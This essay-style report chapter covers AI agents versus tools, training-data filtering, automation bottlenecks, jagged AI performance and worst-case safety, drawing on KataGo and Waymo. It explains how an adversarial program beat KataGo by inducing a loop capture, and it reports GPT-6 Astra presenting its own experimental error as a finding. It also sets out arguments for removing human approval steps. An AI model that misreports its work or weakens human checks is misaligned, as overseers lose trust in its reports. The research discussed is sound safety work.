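1. People want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver wants to arrive, not to own a good set of directions.
2. A person who approves every step slows the work down, and this matters more as the other steps get faster.
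3. As systems improve, the person's corrections become less valuable and may eventually do harm.
4. Systems that choose their own actions learn better than systems that learn from whatever data people give them.
5. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

If these are right, agents will be both more useful and more intelligent, and the people who use them will outcompete those who don't.

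How much an approval step slows work down depends on the work. Suppose each round of antibiotic tests takes ten days, including approval. If approval takes five of those days, removing it doubles the speed, but if it takes one, removing it adds only about 11%. In high-frequency trading, a human decision would take up nearly all the time. Bacteria take a while to grow, so a drug company can keep a person involved for much longer than a trading firm can.

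Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, as an example of human corrections losing their value. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess games end quickly and have a clear result, so over many games players could tell when their own contribution was doing more harm than good. But a drug's side effects may take years to appear, so a company could remove its reviewers long before it knew whether they were useful.

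To illustrate the premise about learning, suppose the chemists want to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses that kills the bacterium. Tests at random doses narrow the range slowly. A system that tests the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, needs only ten tests. AlphaGo, a larger example, reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

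This doesn't show that the system must act without permission, though. A tool can recommend the middle dose and a chemist can test it, which takes longer but loses no information. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a network, such as which part of a picture to examine more closely. These choices improve a system without giving it any power over the outside world.

The claim that an agent can always behave like a tool assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which Gwern says requires enough data. The claim also compares agents and tools only on performance, and a buyer who has to pay for any damage may prefer a system that can't place orders at all.

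*Tools want to become agents* describes another, simpler way for a tool to become an agent. If people ask a tool for the best plan, the best plan may be to let the tool carry it out. The antibiotic company might ask how to find a drug fastest and be told to connect the system to the laboratory. That advice could be correct, so the system wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

Drexler accepts part of this argument. He expects competition to give AI control of decisions where speed is crucial, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. Strategic decisions usually allow more time and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose very little by making the final choice themselves. On this view, the company could let an agent pick each test but decide for itself whether to start trials in people. This works only while leaders can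 judge the options, and Drexler admits that competition may favour appealing advice over good advice.

Gwern's prediction about demand has largely come true since 2025. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that AI companies had informally named that year the "year of the agent", and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to users wanting agents. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, went on general sale in May 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and exceeded $2.5 billion by February 2026.

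People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is still a form of control, but it depends on their noticing a problem in time.

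The history of training also partly supports Gwern. Language models gained their broad knowledge by predicting text, which involves no action in the world, but much of OpenAI's later progress came from training in which models attempt tasks and learn from the results.

This doesn't refute Drexler's claim about strategy, since most agents on sale do bounded jobs that people give them. But it is strong evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would remain a tool by default. Companies that can sell agents will do so, and tools are likely to prevail only where laws, liability or cautious customers favour them.

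### Leaving dangerous material out

Companies that sell general-purpose agents can still try to leave particular gaps in the agents' abilities. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is appealing for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove a trained habit of refusing requests but can't easily add the missing knowledge.

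The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November.

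Controlled experiments with other subjects have gone better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

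Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) found a smaller effect. After the company filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by about a third.

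In one experiment, filtering a subject out of the training data worked better as models grew, even though larger models might be expected to work out more of what is missing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' abilities in neighbouring subjects such as biology. The largest filtered model did about as well at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

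Hacking ability is probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of dangerous biology, because hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skill. Someone looking for a security flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unusual input and test the guess, as programmers do when they fix bugs. Even if a developer deletes every article about cyberattacks, a model that trains on millions of programming tasks will still practise most of these steps. Much of dangerous biology depends on particular facts that experimenters discovered and that a model can't deduce from general principles. The difference is one of degree, since both fields involve reasoning and facts.

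Missing facts can also return through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared there, and a search tool could supply such information. A company that runs its own model can filter the search results too, but it can't do this for a model that people have downloaded.

Filtering also removes knowledge that people need for good purposes. Security teams look for the same flaws as attackers, and a company developing an antibiotic has to know what makes a molecule poisonous. If its model had been trained without information about toxicity, the chemists couldn't use it to check whether their best candidate might kill patients.

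## How an economy uses systems that are strong and weak at once

Whichever system the antibiotic company chooses, designing a molecule is only part of the work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, one to find the molecule and nine to test it and get approval. Even a superhuman chemistry model that found the perfect molecule in a second would save only one year, and patients would still wait nine years for the drug.

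### The speed limit

The same arithmetic applies to any job. Call the time the job takes 1. If a system makes a share *s* of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, the job now takes 1 − *s*, so its speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of the work at most doubles its speed. Automating 90% makes it at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% at most a hundred times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

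The automated share of a job is the share of its time, not of its steps. A system that does nine steps out of ten saves little time if the tenth step takes most of the time. Automation can also create work. If a person has to check the output and this takes 20% of the original time, a job that is 90% automated takes 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the original time, so the gain falls from tenfold to about threefold.

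The formula also shows why the last gaps matter. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten again, although the added 9% is only a tenth as much work as the first 90%.

Cochrane reviews combine all the good studies on a medical question, and each takes a team many months. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, who helped run the 2023 consultant study that named the jagged frontier, describes an attempt to automate these reviews. Researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days. They estimate that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, read the papers, extracted the numbers and ran the statistics, and it was more accurate than human reviewers.

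But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, which reviewers do routinely. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone who understands how research works still has to deal with them before anyone can rely on the reviews. The two days cover only the machine's work. If the human work took just 1% of the original 12 work-years, it would add about six weeks, and the overall gain would be about a hundredfold, which would still be extraordinary.

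Opening a file and sending an email don't take much intelligence, and developers have since given agents tools for both. Other bottlenecks would remain even if models had no weaknesses. One Useful Thing points out that doctors have to recruit, treat and monitor patients for clinical trials, and that the American drug regulator requires people to review applications. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates, most would wait in a queue.

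### One bad step

Speed is not the only thing a weak step can limit. In some jobs, it ruins the quality of everything else. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and it made no difference how well the other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to name a theory of production in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of its steps:

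Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each *q* lies between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).

In a ten-step job, a person might do each step at a quality of 0.9, while a model might do nine at 0.99 and the last at 0.3.

| Who does the work | Average quality of a step | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model alone | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Model does nine steps, person does the tenth | 0.98 | 0.82 |

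The model is better than the person at nine steps out of ten and on average, but its finished work is worse. Together they do more than twice as well as either alone. An employer who looked only at average scores would replace the person and get a worse result.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), add that someone who used to divide the day among ten steps can now spend all of it on one, and will probably do that step better. Improving that step is also worth more than before. If the person raises it from 0.9 to 0.97, the result improves by about 0.06 when the model does the other nine steps, but by less than 0.03 when the person does those too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They also argue that studies will overstate the threat to a job if they estimate it by adding up the tasks AI can do.

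How far this applies depends on the work. If one paragraph of a translation is bad, the others are still usable and an editor can fix it, but one wrong load may make a whole structural calculation worthless.

### From one job to an economy

Economists use the same idea to ask how much AI could speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done by somebody or something. If *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i*, total output is

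Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. It is set below 1, which means that one task does not replace another very easily.

With σ = 1/2, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ. Suppose an economy does 10 units of each of two tasks. Output is 1 / (1/10 + 1/10) = 5. If machines raise the first task a hundredfold, to 1,000 units, output rises to 9.9. Even an infinite amount of the first task would bring output only to 10, because the second task, the "weak link", has not changed.

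Automation still matters a great deal in this model because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that within a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic".

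The model projects that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth will speed up but reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model head to infinity around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simple example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because production requires every link to work and an attacker has to break only one.

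Many people who work on AI expect far faster growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But some critics accept the bottlenecks and expect automation to come sooner. For that reason, Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. Seventy years of economic data can't settle how soon automation will come, because they show how quickly businesses automated tasks with machines that each did one kind of thing. A general-purpose model might take over the remaining tasks faster, or might get stuck on a few of them.

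### The consultant experiment

These models assume that a firm knows which steps to give to the machine. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested what happens when people have to work that out for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to use it.

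About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market, plan its launch and write the publicity. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Scores rose by 43% for the half who had done worse on an earlier test without AI, compared with 17% for the stronger half.

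The others had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the notes contained a crucial detail. Without AI, about 84% reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so, and the training did not help.

The researchers picked the brand problem because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how often such problems come up in ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well find the detail in the interviews. But the experiment still shows that skilled professionals, working on problems from their own field, could not tell which of two ordinary tasks the model would get wrong. This kind of misplaced trust can cause accidents as well as bad advice.

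Later studies have mostly found average gains, though the effect varies with the worker and the task. In a field study, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant let customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners improved most, while the best staff worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it.

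### When nobody can see the gaps

An employer who knew which tasks a model does badly could avoid using it for them. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what happens when users know only how good a model is on average.

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and makes the best guess it can in between. If a task lies at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

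ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the pylons are placed at random, the span under a walker's feet is on average twice as long as the average span.

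Suppose a hospital will accept an average of no more than 6 metres. It should adopt the model if it goes by the engineer's figure, but not if it goes by the figure its staff would experience. Gans argues that the hospital would be right to refuse. Employers who ignore impressive benchmark scores may therefore not be timid or ignorant.

The developer could change the hospital's decision by building a better model. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4, so the hospital would adopt the model. Staff would still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans, which may be why models keep making surprising mistakes as their scores rise. Alternatively, the hospital can find out where the pylons are and use the original model only on the short spans. It then benefits from a model that it would be right to reject if it couldn't tell which spans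 were short. Gans calls this calibration. A developer can help by making the model report how uncertain it is, or decline to answer. Without such help, people have to learn where the pylons are from experience, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once.

Gans did not test this theory on real users. It assumes that people's tasks fall evenly along the line. If people mostly ask common questions, on which AI models have had plenty of training, they will encounter fewer long gaps than the theory predicts. If they mostly ask for help with things they can't do themselves, they may encounter more.

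Survey results fit the theory at least loosely. Prunty and colleagues note that reliability was the top concern in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users and that business leaders often rank it above cost as a barrier to using AI.

Better models may also make it harder to learn where AI is strong and where it is weak. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test from mid-2026 in which weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable output. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by comparing several sources. Unusable output is easy to spot, but finding a missing detail may take as long as doing the work, so checking could again reduce the gain from using AI, as it did when a tenfold gain shrank to threefold.

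### Real work at Epoch

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own employees' tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to a model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, both averaging 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

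A score of 65% does not mean that the model saves 65% of the time a person would spend on the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would reject or revise each of these pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A colleague who used that result without rechecking the setup would have been worse off than with no result.

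The November models still tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have fixed these weaknesses.

The test makes models look slightly worse than they are because it drops tasks they have mastered, leaving those they still fail. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

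Results are more favourable for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and that took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether the AI's version is as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, reports that the best model completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. Models do best at audio, images, reports and gathering data. They do worst at projects where many files have to be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and they also often fail at programming projects.

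Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the average score at Epoch rose by about a quarter, from 65% to 82%. On the freelance projects, where work either passes or fails, the score more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if many projects had been failing because of one or two remaining flaws.

The freelance test leaves out conversations with the client, physical work and projects that last for months. Many jobs consist mostly of such work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Mollick says Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

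Even within a job done entirely on a computer, AI agents do some tasks much more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without help on its researchers' tasks succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager can't replace a researcher with these agents, but can have them monitor training runs so that researchers don't have to.

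### Helping workers or replacing them

A system complements workers when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable, and substitutes for them when an employer can do without them. Weak links make the first outcome more likely, since somebody has to do the step the machine does badly. But how many people that step needs depends on how much work there is. Suppose a legal department can now handle three times as many contracts per person. It needs all its staff if the company signs three times as many contracts, but only a third of them if the number of contracts stays the same, even if their judgment is essential.

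How workers fare depends on demand as well as ability. They do best when the machine leaves them an important step that few other people can do, and when cheaper work leads customers to buy much more of it. They do badly if anybody can do the remaining step, such as pressing a button to approve an order.

A further hypothesis is that systems with uneven abilities replace people less suddenly, which gives workers more warning. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which requires a score of 90. A system that scores 85 on every step fails them all this year, but if it improves by five points, it passes them all next year, and the job disappears after hardly changing. A system that already scores 99 on eight steps but 60 and 40 on the other two takes over most of the job now, and the worker has years to adapt to what is left.

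The hypothesis is plausible, but it compares ideal cases. The even system would be useful for first drafts before it passed, so employers would get some warning. The uneven system could end just as abruptly, because once a firm has automated nine steps, a single improvement in the tenth removes its last reason to employ anyone. One Useful Thing expects such sudden changes because AI companies concentrate on whatever weakness is holding a product back. For years, for example, models could summarise a book but had to build slides about it by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw readable text, the company's software could produce each slide as a finished picture. Mollick recommends watching these bottlenecks instead of benchmarks.

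### Jobs so far

The national evidence is divided, and the best-known studies predate the current models. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. The two results are compatible if employers mostly respond by hiring fewer beginners, since the Danish workers already had jobs.

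Anthropic's study of its own staff provides similar evidence. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires. About a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. But Anthropic was growing so fast that its total number of technical hires still rose.

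The study also shows that output per person can grow at different rates within one company. Between December 2025 and May 2026, engineers' code contributions rose about 5.1 times and contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, but deals per salesperson rose only 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. Selling and recruiting depend on other people, who take time to decide. Some of the extra code may also have little value, because the figure measures only the number of contributions.

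Anthropic sells these tools and uses them more heavily than almost anyone, so other employers may be years behind it or may never follow. Official figures are harder to interpret. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000, but the statistics office does not say whether AI played a part. Self-employment fell nationwide in the same period, mainly because the authorities began enforcing rules against disguised employment.

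The decline in junior hiring could eventually create a new bottleneck if AI is causing it. At Epoch, models do badly at steps such as choosing a good experiment and noticing that a result is an error. People usually learn to do these steps by spending years on the easier ones. A company that stops paying beginners to do the easy work saves money now, but it will need another way to train the people who check the models' work.

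## Better than people on average, worse in some cases

How closely people need to check a system depends on what they mean by "safe". Average harm is the harm the system does across everything people use it for, such as injuries per million miles. Worst-case harm is the harm it does in the conditions it handles worst, however rare. Harm under attack is the harm it does when somebody finds those conditions and creates them on purpose. A system can do less harm than people on average and still do far more in the worst case or under attack.

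Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis with human drivers, whose crashes injure one person a day on average. The drivers make their mistakes independently, so even on the worst day in ten years only about six people get hurt. The city then switches to driverless taxis, which cut these ordinary injuries by 80%. But all 1,000 cars run the same software, and it mishandles a kind of flash flood that comes once in ten years. When the flood comes, cars all over the city drive into the water and 500 people get hurt.

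| Measure | Human drivers | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in a year without a flood | 365 | 73 |
| Average injuries a year, including floods | 365 | 123 |
| Injuries on the worst day in ten years | About 6 | About 500 |

The switch spares 242 people a year on average, and the city should probably make it. But its hospitals, which can cope with six injured people in a day, may not be able to handle 500. The city may also not know about the flaw, because in most years there will be 73 injuries and nothing unusual will happen.

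The system's average performance stops mattering if an attacker can cause its failures deliberately. This flaw was tolerable only because floods are rare. If somebody could set off the same failure once a month with a fake road sign, 6,000 people a year would get hurt.

### The Go program and the loop

Go programs show that a system can be very skilled on average and still be vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download, which had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict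 KataGo's replies. It could run any position through that network but couldn't read the weights.

The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this and trained a new adversary. It got KataGo to build a circular chain of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole chain. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

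KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an adversary. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. No single rating of playing strength can represent these results.

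People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *ResTNet* that amateurs can now easily beat superhuman programs this way. The detailed evidence comes from an expert, so "easily" may be too strong for a beginner, but an attacker can be much weaker than KataGo and still win.

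KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from looped positions. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the patched program while that program was examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

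| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| More looped positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | 42% |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used on the nine-round defender, beat it 81% of the time at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Wu and colleagues' network, which mixes two designs, cut an existing attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 set openings. But Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a fixed attack is easy compared with withstanding an attacker who adapts.

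In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but the underlying flaw remains. Loops of stones vary in size, what they enclose and how they touch other groups. There are too many combinations to add by hand, whereas a person usually understands the idea after a few examples.

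Go should have been easy to defend, because the rules limit an attacker's moves and the defender is far better than any human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the 97% loss rate is weak evidence of how often attacks on other systems would work. But it does show that a system far better than people at a task isn't necessarily hard for them to beat. Whether the flaw matters depends on the use. KataGo is still an excellent teacher, because a student gains nothing by tricking it, but betting money on it against strangers would be unwise.

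### Waymo's average and its freeways

A driverless taxi's rare failures matter even when nobody is attacking it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same streets. By its estimates, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer in total, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

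The human figure comes from police reports. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive most in each city and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. These choices affect the result, but an outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes in that study, though its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than people's.

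The baseline for Waymo's safety record is the average driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of good sensors and automatic braking. That criticism matters when asking whether Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a new car. For public safety, though, the average driver is a reasonable baseline, because pedestrians share the road with the drivers who are actually there.

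The improvement is also uneven. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while people would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169, perhaps because other drivers cause many of them.

Even Waymo's 271 million miles can't rule out rare disasters. If a type of accident has never happened in *n* miles, its rate could be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at 95% confidence. An accident that Waymo has never had could therefore happen as often as once every 90 million miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if Waymo's software did all that driving, the accident could happen up to about 33,000 times a year.

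The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Construction zones were one of the hard parts for Waymo's cars. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides after cars drove into closed work zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In such a recall, the company reports a defect to the federal safety agency and must correct it, usually by updating the software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

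The corrections didn't fix the problem. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars failed to recognise closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, three cars entered a work zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it. Waymo tightened its restrictions that day, but three days later, three more cars drove into a work zone marked off with cones.

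On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The department based the ban on a failure that kept happening after Waymo said it had dealt with it, in places where people work on foot beside fast traffic. None of the eleven cases caused a collision or an injury, and the department's published reasons don't include how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the ban doesn't show that Waymo is worse than people on freeways.

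Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed lanes and has no final repair yet. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The other followed a crash in May. A Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Almost any human driver would remember an officer who had been out of sight for a few seconds.

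Waymo's real cars share flaws, as the cars in the imaginary fleet did. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in spring 2026 because they could slow down for a flooded road without stopping, and regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Shared software also lets Waymo change every car's instructions within days, which nobody can do for human drivers. But the update has to work, and federal investigators are now examining nearly 3,000 cars that may have kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

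### Diagnosis in simulated cases

The evidence for Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, comes from simulations, whereas Waymo has a record on real streets. *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) describes MAI-DxO as software that simulates a panel of physicians. According to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*, it starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it has enough evidence to settle on a diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than answering a multiple-choice exam question that supplies all the facts.

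*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that Microsoft's AI system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the physicians' rate. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was good at diagnosing rare diseases but bad at diagnosing common ones.

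The 2025 test couldn't settle this because all 304 cases came from a journal series of difficult diagnoses. The Stack reports that the human baseline was a panel of 21 American and British doctors, and the system outperformed them on these cases. A hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists, who would be a higher baseline.

A score of 85% also doesn't measure how serious the errors in the other 15% are. Suppose a doctor misses 20 cases in 100, all of them mild infections that clear up anyway, while a system misses ten, two of which are fatal heart attacks. The system is more accurate, but more of its patients die. A fair comparison of safety must weigh each error by the harm it causes, including harm from unnecessary tests.

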